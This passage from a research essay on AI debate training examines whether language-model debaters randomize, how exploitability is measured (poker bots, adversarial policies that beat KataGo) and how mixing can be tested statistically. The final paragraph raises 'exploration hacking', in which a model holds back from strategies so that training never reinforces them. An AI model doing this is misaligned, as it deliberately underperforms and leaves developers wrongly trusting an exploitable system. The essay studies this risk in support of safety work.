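They also cut the learning rate to a quarter of what they used for Alice alone and trained both debaters together, which probably made training more stable. In preliminary runs against a critic that didn't learn, Alice did no better than without a critic. This fits the theory, since training against a fixed opponent rewards whatever single strategy beats it.

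These experiments measure accuracy, reward, the judge's performance and win rates between checkpoints, but not how exploitable the debaters are or how random their arguments are. The win rates that Arnesen and colleagues report can't reveal mixed play, since a debater can win half its games against every other checkpoint and still lose to an opponent trained against it. The experiments therefore leave open whether trained debaters mix their arguments, and whether they do so in the right proportions.

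### How well language models randomize

More is known about whether language models can randomize without special training. A model may choose the wrong probabilities, or it may be unable to act on the right ones. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested for these two failures separately in six recent models, three with public weights (Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three that he accessed through their makers' services (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash).

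To test whether the models could carry out a mixed strategy, he told them to choose one letter with a stated probability, between 1 and 99 percent, and the other letter otherwise. Each decision began in a fresh conversation. When allowed to reason first, Gemma and Qwen chose the likelier letter in all 3,840 decisions with unequal probabilities. Haiku and Gemini also always chose it, and Luna did in all but 6 of 960 decisions. Models told to choose a letter 75 percent of the time therefore chose it practically every time.

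Reasoning made Nemotron and Qwen worse at matching the stated probabilities. Nemotron chose the less likely letter 1,450 times when it answered immediately but only 46 times after reasoning. Qwen's average error rose from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points. A higher sampling temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, made Qwen's immediate answers less extreme, but it didn't make any of the three public models match the stated probabilities.

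Showing a model its previous choices didn't solve the problem either. In sequences of ten decisions with equal probabilities, most models came close to an even split by switching letters almost every time. Gemma chose each letter exactly five times in each of its 48 sequences, so anyone who had seen the first nine choices could have predicted the tenth.

The other test was a version of matching pennies. One player, called Row, wants to match and chooses Top or Bottom. The other, called Column, wants to mismatch and chooses Left or Right. Foster multiplied Row's prize for matching on Top and Left by k, relative to a base prize. In equilibrium, each player's probabilities make the other indifferent, so Row should still choose Top half the time, while Column should choose Left with probability 1/k. (The game is zero-sum, apart from a constant, only when k is 2.)

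When reasoning, all six models responded to their own prize instead. At k = 8, they chose Top between 95 and 99.7 percent of the time. In the earlier experiment that Foster modeled his on, 96 percent of people also chose Top. At k = 2, where both options are equally good, the models' choices looked evenly split, but only because Foster varied the order of the options. Gemma picked the first option listed in all 1,440 of its decisions as Row.

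Foster read 68 of the replies. In all the sampled replies from Gemma and Qwen, and all of those from Haiku playing Column, the model computed the equilibrium and then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then continued "But since I have to pick one" and chose Top. *Failure to Mix* (2025) found the same with earlier models, which worked out the correct strategy but failed to carry it out.

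*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) studied language models in a setting where the equilibrium was to choose uniformly at random. Weaker models behaved deterministically whatever the prompt, while stronger ones randomized more, especially when told in the prompt that uniform play was the equilibrium. Against weaker opponents, the strong models stopped randomizing and exploited the opponents' patterns. This makes sense against an opponent with a known weakness, and a debater in self-play has the same reason to stop mixing if its opponent can be beaten in the same way.

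### Supplying the randomness

The simplest fix is to give the model a source of random numbers. Foster provided an optional tool that returned a number between 0 and 1. The table shows each model's average error in following stated probabilities, and how often it used the tool in matching pennies at k = 4 and k = 8, where Column's equilibrium probabilities are unequal.

| Model | Average error without tool (percentage points) | Average error with tool (percentage points) | Use of the tool in the game |
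|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | nearly always |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 38% at k = 8 |
| Gemma 4 | 17.6 | 0.9 | 7% |
| Qwen3.8 | 18.4 | 1.4 | 62% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 94% |

With the tool, the errors are about as small as chance alone would produce in samples of this size, so the models could carry out a mixture that someone else had chosen.

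In the game, the models had to decide whether to randomize and with what probabilities. To test whether an opponent could profit from these choices, Foster found the best reply to half of each model's decisions and tried it against the other half. Against Haiku and Luna, the opponent made no detectable gain. Against the other four models, it earned about 4 to 14 percent more than it would in equilibrium. Nemotron almost always used the tool but remained exploitable, partly because its choices as Column stayed far from equilibrium.

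If the right probabilities are known, Foster recommends telling the model what they are and giving it a randomizing device. In a debate they usually aren't known, because they depend on how well each argument does against each way the opponent might prepare.

A debater could instead receive a random number in its prompt, for example one sent privately by the judge. It then wouldn't have to decide to ask for one, but reinforcement learning could still favor a single argument. Against an opponent that usually prepares for B, opening with A is the best response whatever the number is, so training would teach the debater to ignore it. The number helps the debater carry out a mixed strategy, but the training method must still give it a reason to keep mixing.

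Fictitious play might work if combined with giving the debater a random number that determines which of its past versions to imitate. Neural versions of fictitious play already train a second network to imitate the average of past policies. Applying this to debaters is speculative, and it is unclear how much compute it would take to train enough versions.

An entropy bonus is easier to add, but a model can increase it by varying its wording, which gives no protection. Suppose argument A can be worded in a million times as many ways as argument B, and the bonus rewards entropy over complete texts with α = 0.1. The debater would then open with A more than 99.9 percent of the time, even against an opponent that always prepares for A, because A's many wordings give a larger bonus. This strategy guarantees barely more than 0.5.

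Using the original language model as the reference, rather than a uniform one, avoids rewarding variety of wording but preserves the model's habits. If the original model opens with A 99 percent of the time, the opponent's reference is an even split and α is again 0.1, the debater settles at opening with A about 77 percent of the time. This guarantees about 0.59, slightly less than always opening with B would. In principle, moving the reference to the latest policy, as R-NaD does, would gradually remove the bias. A developer could also apply the entropy bonus only to the choice of argument, for example by having the debater pick from a short private list of planned openings before it writes.

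## Telling whether a debater plays the equilibrium

The debate in which the honest debater opens with argument A or B, while its opponent prepares for one of them, has a value of about 0.729. Suppose a developer has an opponent that plays its half of the equilibrium, preparing for A three times in seven, and tests four debaters against it:

| Honest debater | Wins overall | Wins when opponent prepared for A | Wins when opponent prepared for B | Exploitability |
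|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always opens with A | 0.729 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.229 |
| Always opens with B | 0.729 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.129 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 0.729 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.029 |
| Opens with A three times in seven | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0 |

The overall win rates are identical, although an opponent that learns the first debater's habit will hold it to 0.5.

In every equilibrium, all the pure strategies in a player's support do equally well against the opponent's equilibrium strategy, because otherwise the player would gain by moving weight to the better ones. An equilibrium opponent therefore makes a debater *indifferent* among these strategies, so we cannot tell from the debater's results whether it uses them in the wrong proportions. We can detect only choices that do worse than those in the support, such as a third argument that won 40 percent of the time against either preparation.

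*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) reports an example of this in Leduc poker, a simplified poker game. A near-equilibrium strategy played against an agent that was slightly more exploitable than a player who moves at random. The near-equilibrium strategy won only 30 percent of what a best response could have won. In Liar's Dice it won 87 percent. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar result for learning agents playing repeated matching pennies. Some chose one action up to nine times as often as the other, but in almost every pairing both sides earned about the same.

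The developer can still find the first debater's weakness by sorting the debates by the opponent's preparation, as the table does. About 20 debates of each kind give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between 0.5 and 0.9 at the 5 percent significance level. But in real debates, the opponent has far more than two possible preparations.

### Searching for the best reply

In a small enough game, a tester can fix one player's strategy and compute the exact best reply by working backward from the end.

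A tester can measure the sum of two players' exploitabilities without knowing the value of the game, because the value cancels out, as Timbers and colleagues show. Suppose the honest debater always opens with B and its opponent prepares for A and B equally often. The best reply to the honest debater holds it to 0.6, and the best reply to the opponent wins 0.75. The difference, 0.15, is the sum of the two exploitabilities, 0.129 and 0.021.

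*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses exact best replies, computed by linear programming. The paper's stated reason is that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents, which exploit those opponents' quirks but are easy to exploit themselves.

Computing an exact best reply takes 30 millionths of a second for Leduc poker. It is barely feasible for limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points, and infeasible for the no-limit version, which has about 10¹⁶⁰. A debate is larger still, since even a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10⁴⁵⁰ possible sequences of 150 words.

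In large games, testers therefore look for a good reply instead of the best one. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, did this for no-limit Texas hold'em between two players. Their method plays against a poker program as follows:

1. It keeps a probability for each of the 1,326 pairs of private cards that the program may hold. After each of the program's actions, it updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule, using the program's own strategy.
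2. For each possible bet, it estimates its winnings on the assumption that nobody bets again after the program's reply.
3. It makes the move with the highest estimate.

Because the method plays legal poker, it cannot win more on average than a true best response. Its average winnings are therefore a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

In a 2016 computer poker competition, the best three programs differed by less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand in matches against each other, the big blind being the larger of two forced bets. Lisý and Bowling tested the second and third of these programs, along with two older ones, and found that each could lose more than 3,180 thousandths per hand. A player that folds every hand loses only 750. Their test won less against the third-placed program than against the second-placed one, although the third had lost to the second in the competition.

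A low result does not show that a program is safe, because the method may have missed the best reply. A player that always calls can lose about 50 big blinds per hand. Against that player, the method wins nothing if it can only fold or call, 34 big blinds if it can also make large bets from the start, and 49 if it makes them only in the last two rounds.

Another test used a program that took full account of the cards but considered only a few bet sizes. An opponent limited to the same sizes could win at most 90 units per hand from it, but the method won 2,403 when it could choose among 56 bet sizes. Similarly, a tester who sorts a debater's arguments into a few types and tries only standard rebuttals to each could miss most of the debater's exploitability.

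### Strong programs that lose to weak opponents

The poker method relies on a rule of thumb about how hands end. Timbers and colleagues replaced it with a learner that combines search and reinforcement learning and is trained to beat one fixed agent. In small games, where they could calculate the maximum possible winnings exactly, the learner won 93 percent of that maximum against the Leduc agent and 97 percent against a similar agent in Liar's Dice.

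They then trained opponents against their own versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by self-play. Their Go agent won every game against two established Go programs, but the trained opponent still learned to beat it by steering the game into final positions that the agent wrongly evaluated as wins. Human players would have removed the dead stones and awarded the agent the game, but most Go software doesn't remove them. The more the agent searched before each move, the longer the opponent took to find the exploit.

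In chess, Timbers and colleagues could exploit an agent trained for 50,000 steps but not one trained for 100,000 or more. They suspect that the opponent they trained to exploit the stronger agents never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. Like the poker method, a trained opponent gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

Timbers and colleagues suggest also measuring how much training it takes to find an exploit. By the usual measure, a strong chess program that loses to one line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, but the strong program's weakness is much harder to find.

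*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents trained against KataGo, an open-source Go program. They won more than 99 percent of games when KataGo did not search, and more than 97 percent when it searched enough to play at a superhuman level. Amateurs can beat these opponents. The main attack exploits KataGo's misjudgment of ring-shaped groups of stones, and one of the researchers learned to use it by hand against several superhuman programs.

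KataGo's developer then added positions from such attacks to its training data. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a newly retrained opponent still won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 version, which searched 65,536 steps per move. The original attack had won more often against an undefended version, so the extra training made attacks harder but did not prevent them. The researchers tested three defenses, and none withstood newly trained opponents.

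A player can therefore be very strong against ordinary opponents and still be easy to exploit. But Go has perfect information, so a perfect player would never need to randomize. KataGo loses because it misjudges positions, whereas the debater that always opens with A loses because its opponent can predict it.

A tester can separate these two causes by choosing the argument for the debater. Suppose a trained opponent holds a debater to a win rate of 0.5. The tester tosses a fair coin before each debate, tells only the debater whether to use A or B, and trains a new opponent. If the debater's win rate rises to about 0.70, the problem was that it was predictable. If the win rate stays at 0.5, the arguments are weak, and randomizing between them won't help.

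### Lessons from tennis

Statistical tests of mixing don't require a trained opponent. Economists have applied them to tennis, where a server aims left or right and the receiver has to guess, at least in part. In equilibrium, the server wins equally often in both directions, and the direction of each serve is independent of earlier serves. In 2001, Walker and Wooders found that the win rates of top professionals fitted the first condition, but that the players switched direction too often to fit the second.

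*Equilibrium or Simple Rule at Wimbledon?* applies the same analysis to a wider set of matches, including women's and junior ones. The data pass Walker and Wooders's tests, but the study finds the evidence mixed. The test for equal win rates may lack the power to detect real differences, and a player's choice may depend on earlier serves, their success or the time elapsed.

Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play*, studied nearly half a million tennis serves from more than 3,000 matches. Win rates fitted the theory very closely for men and somewhat less well for women, and higher-ranked players came closer to it. They contrast these results with those from laboratory games, in which students neither mix in the right proportions nor choose independently from one round to the next.

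They also argue that the statistical tests in earlier work were not valid. *Nash at Wimbledon*, an earlier version of the study, makes an exception for Walker and Wooders's data, which had many points per match and few matches. A tester who runs 20 debates on each of 1,000 questions would have few debates per question and many questions, so the older test would be a poor choice.

In the A/B debate, the difference between A's win rate and B's depends on how often the opponent prepares for A, but not on how often the honest debater chooses A. So if A and B win equally often, the opponent is mixing correctly, but the honest debater may not be. Similarly, equal win rates for serves to the left and right are evidence that receivers guess in the right proportions.

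Testing the honest debater requires comparing its win rates across the opponent's preparations, which takes many debates when the error is small. The debater that tosses a fair coin wins 70 percent of the time against one preparation and 75 percent against the other, and detecting that difference with 80 percent probability takes about 1,250 debates against each.

### How many plays a frequency test needs

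If the tester knows the right proportions, counting the debater's choices is more direct. In the exclusive-or game, each prover should send 1 with probability 0.5. Suppose the tester accepts a 5 percent risk of wrongly accusing a fair prover and wants an 80 percent chance of catching a prover that sends 1 with probability 0.6.

Over n independent plays, the fraction of 1s has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n for the fair prover and about 0.49/√n for the biased one. The 5 percent risk, split between both directions, puts the cutoff 1.96 standard deviations above 0.5. For the biased prover to exceed the cutoff 80 percent of the time, its mean has to lie 0.84 of its own standard deviations above the cutoff. The two distances must add up to 0.1:

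1.96 × 0.5/√n + 0.84 × 0.49/√n = 0.1,

which gives n = (1.392/0.1)² ≈ 194.

The number of plays needed to detect a departure from equilibrium grows with the inverse square of the size of the departure. It takes about 783 plays to tell a 55/45 split from a fair coin. In the A/B debate, it takes about 380 to tell a fair coin from the optimal probability of 3/7, although a debater who uses the coin loses only 0.029. Foster tested six language models on matching pennies. For each role and prize setting, he collected 1,440 replies from each model with public weights, which gave him about an 88 percent chance of detecting a departure of five percentage points from one half, after allowing for the six settings he tested.

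The formula assumes that the plays are independent. A debater that alternates between A and B passes the test for equal frequencies, but anyone who remembers its last opening can predict its next one. The tester should also count how often consecutive choices differ, which should be about half the time for a fair coin. About 20 pairs of consecutive choices are enough to catch a debater that switches 80 percent of the time.

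Most of Foster's models would fail this second test because they alternated when they could see their earlier choices. When the probabilities were unequal, two of them kept their counts close to the target proportions instead of choosing independently. Gemma 4, told to choose a letter one time in three, chose it exactly three times out of ten in 44 of its 48 sequences. Independent choices would have produced that count in about 12.

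### Rerunning the same prompt

A single transcript is almost no evidence of whether a debater is mixing. A debater that opens with A may always do so, or it may have drawn A with probability 3/7. Transcripts on many different questions aren't enough either, because a debater may follow a fixed rule that selects A on some questions and B on others, and an opponent that sees the question can learn that rule. In one version of Foster's game, for example, Gemma 4's choices split evenly because it always picked the option that the prompt listed first.

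A tester can give a language model the same prompt many times, whereas a tennis player cannot replay the same point. To test how a debater opens, the tester can generate 194 openings to the same question without running any full debates.

Each rerun should keep what the opponent knows fixed and redraw what it doesn't know. The question stays the same because the opponent sees it, but if the judge privately sends the debater a random number, each rerun needs a new one. Otherwise, a debater that uses the number correctly would choose the same argument every time, and the tester would wrongly conclude that it never mixes.

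The model also has to be tested at the settings it will have in real debates. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, tested three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters on five small games with hidden information. At temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely next word, its action did not depend on the state of the game at all in 16 of 46 combinations of model, game and opponent. At temperature 0.2, this happened in only 5.

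### Varying the words or varying the argument

The 194 openings will probably all differ in wording, so the tester has to sort them by argument before counting. Measuring the entropy of the whole text is no substitute, because it is the sum of the entropy of the choice of argument and the average entropy of the wording given the argument. The optimal choice between A and B has 0.985 bits. If the wording contributes 80 bits, a debater that always opens with A has 80 bits in total and the optimal debater has 80.985. A 2 percent error in the estimated total would hide the difference.

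For this purpose, two openings count as the same choice if every preparation works equally well against both. The tester can check this by comparing how each opening does against an opponent prepared for A and against one prepared for B. Openings are the same choice when the same rebuttal defeats them, even if they quote different passages, and different choices when they need different rebuttals, even if they make the same claim.

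Grouping a debater's arguments too broadly can hide a weakness. In tennis, for example, win rates that look equal when every serve counts as left or right may differ once serves at the receiver's body are counted separately. Grouping arguments too narrowly makes a predictable debater look random, because changes of wording count as changes of strategy.

### When the best strategy looks like a mistake

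An honest debater that mixes optimally will sometimes seem to have chosen badly. In 9 debates out of 49, it opens with A when the opponent has prepared for A. It then wins only half the time, although B would have won 90 percent of the time. A judge who reads the transcript sees that the debater didn't use its stronger argument, and may conclude that it doesn't understand the question or is holding something back. The opponent has an incentive to encourage either conclusion.

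Suppose the judge's suspicion lowers the debater's chance of winning by 0.1 whenever it opens with A. The debater should still open with A three times in seven, because the penalty is the same whatever the opponent prepared for and so doesn't change what the opponent gains by preparing for A instead of B. The opponent responds by preparing for A only twice in seven debates, and the value falls from 0.729 to 0.686. If the penalty reaches 0.3, A never does better than B, and the honest debater can guarantee only 0.6, which it can do by always opening with B, so randomizing no longer helps.

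The judge can check the rule a debater uses to choose its move, instead of the move itself. For example, the judge could privately send a random number from 1 to 7, and the debater could record in a sealed note that it plays A on 1 to 3 and B otherwise. After the verdict, the judge opens the note and checks that the debater followed it. The note also gives the mixture, so the tester doesn't have to estimate it from hundreds of plays.

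The three commercial models in Foster's tests followed this kind of rule in about 99 percent of decisions when they had stated probabilities and a random-number tool.

### Measurements on language models

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, measured how exploitable language models are in rock-paper-scissors. They read a model's probability for each move and had an adversary play the counter to the most likely one. They compared versions of Llama 3.1 before and after training to follow instructions. Over 500 games of ten rounds, the 70-billion-parameter base model lost 15 percentage points more rounds than it won. Meta's instruction-trained version lost 50 points more. A player that chose uniformly at random would have broken even.

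The gap was wider in a game where the model hides in one of seven places and the adversary searches one. Hiding at random wins six times in seven, for a net score of 71.4 points. The base model scored 51 and the instruction-trained model scored −38. Their shortfalls from 71.4 are again lower bounds on exploitability, since the adversary considers only the current round. The results matter for debate because developers usually start from instruction-trained models.

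Foster's models were much easier to exploit without the random-number tool, and the best reply earned 16 to 56 percent more than it would have in equilibrium, depending on the model. Even with the tool, finding no detectable gain doesn't prove that a model can't be exploited. Foster found none against Claude Haiku 5.5, but his data don't rule out a gain of up to 14 percent for an opponent that knew Haiku's exact probabilities.

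*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) uses exploitability as a training reward. The model reads a payoff table, writes a mixed strategy for each player, and gets a higher reward when the pair is less exploitable. This tests whether a model can work out the right mixture. Foster's models often could, but they still played a single action.

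Kingston and colleagues scored individual decisions against a near-equilibrium strategy for each game. To measure randomization, they compared each action's value with the best action's value, then compared the result with that of a player who moves at random. The models did clearly better than the random player in 100 of 180 cases and clearly worse in 39. But by the indifference argument, every action in the support has the same value against an equilibrium opponent, so this score can detect poor actions but probably not a model that always plays the same good one.

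The models' actions were best responses to their stated beliefs about the opponent's hidden information 39 to 53 percent of the time, compared with 36 to 38 percent by chance. The questions about beliefs and actions described the opponent differently, which may explain some of the mismatch, but a tester should not rely on a debater's own account of how it plays.

*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) reports that language models do not play close to equilibrium in poker, though large enough ones can beat opponents that also don't play the equilibrium.

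Nobody seems to have published a measurement of exploitability for language-model debaters. The obvious method is to freeze the debater and the judge and train a new opponent against them. That opponent might learn to fool the judge instead of anticipating the debater's arguments. This would still count as exploitability, because the judge's verdict decides the game, but randomizing the debater's arguments might not reduce it. The test in which the tester chooses the debater's argument by coin toss would help distinguish these cases.

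A harder problem arises if the new opponent starts from the same language model as the debater. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out what a developer would have to show to rely on debate training, including that training has reached an equilibrium. The main concern is *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying strategies that would earn more reward, so that training never reinforces them. The sketch calls the lack of robust guarantees against this "a major gap". If the new opponent held back in this way, an exploitable debater would look safe.
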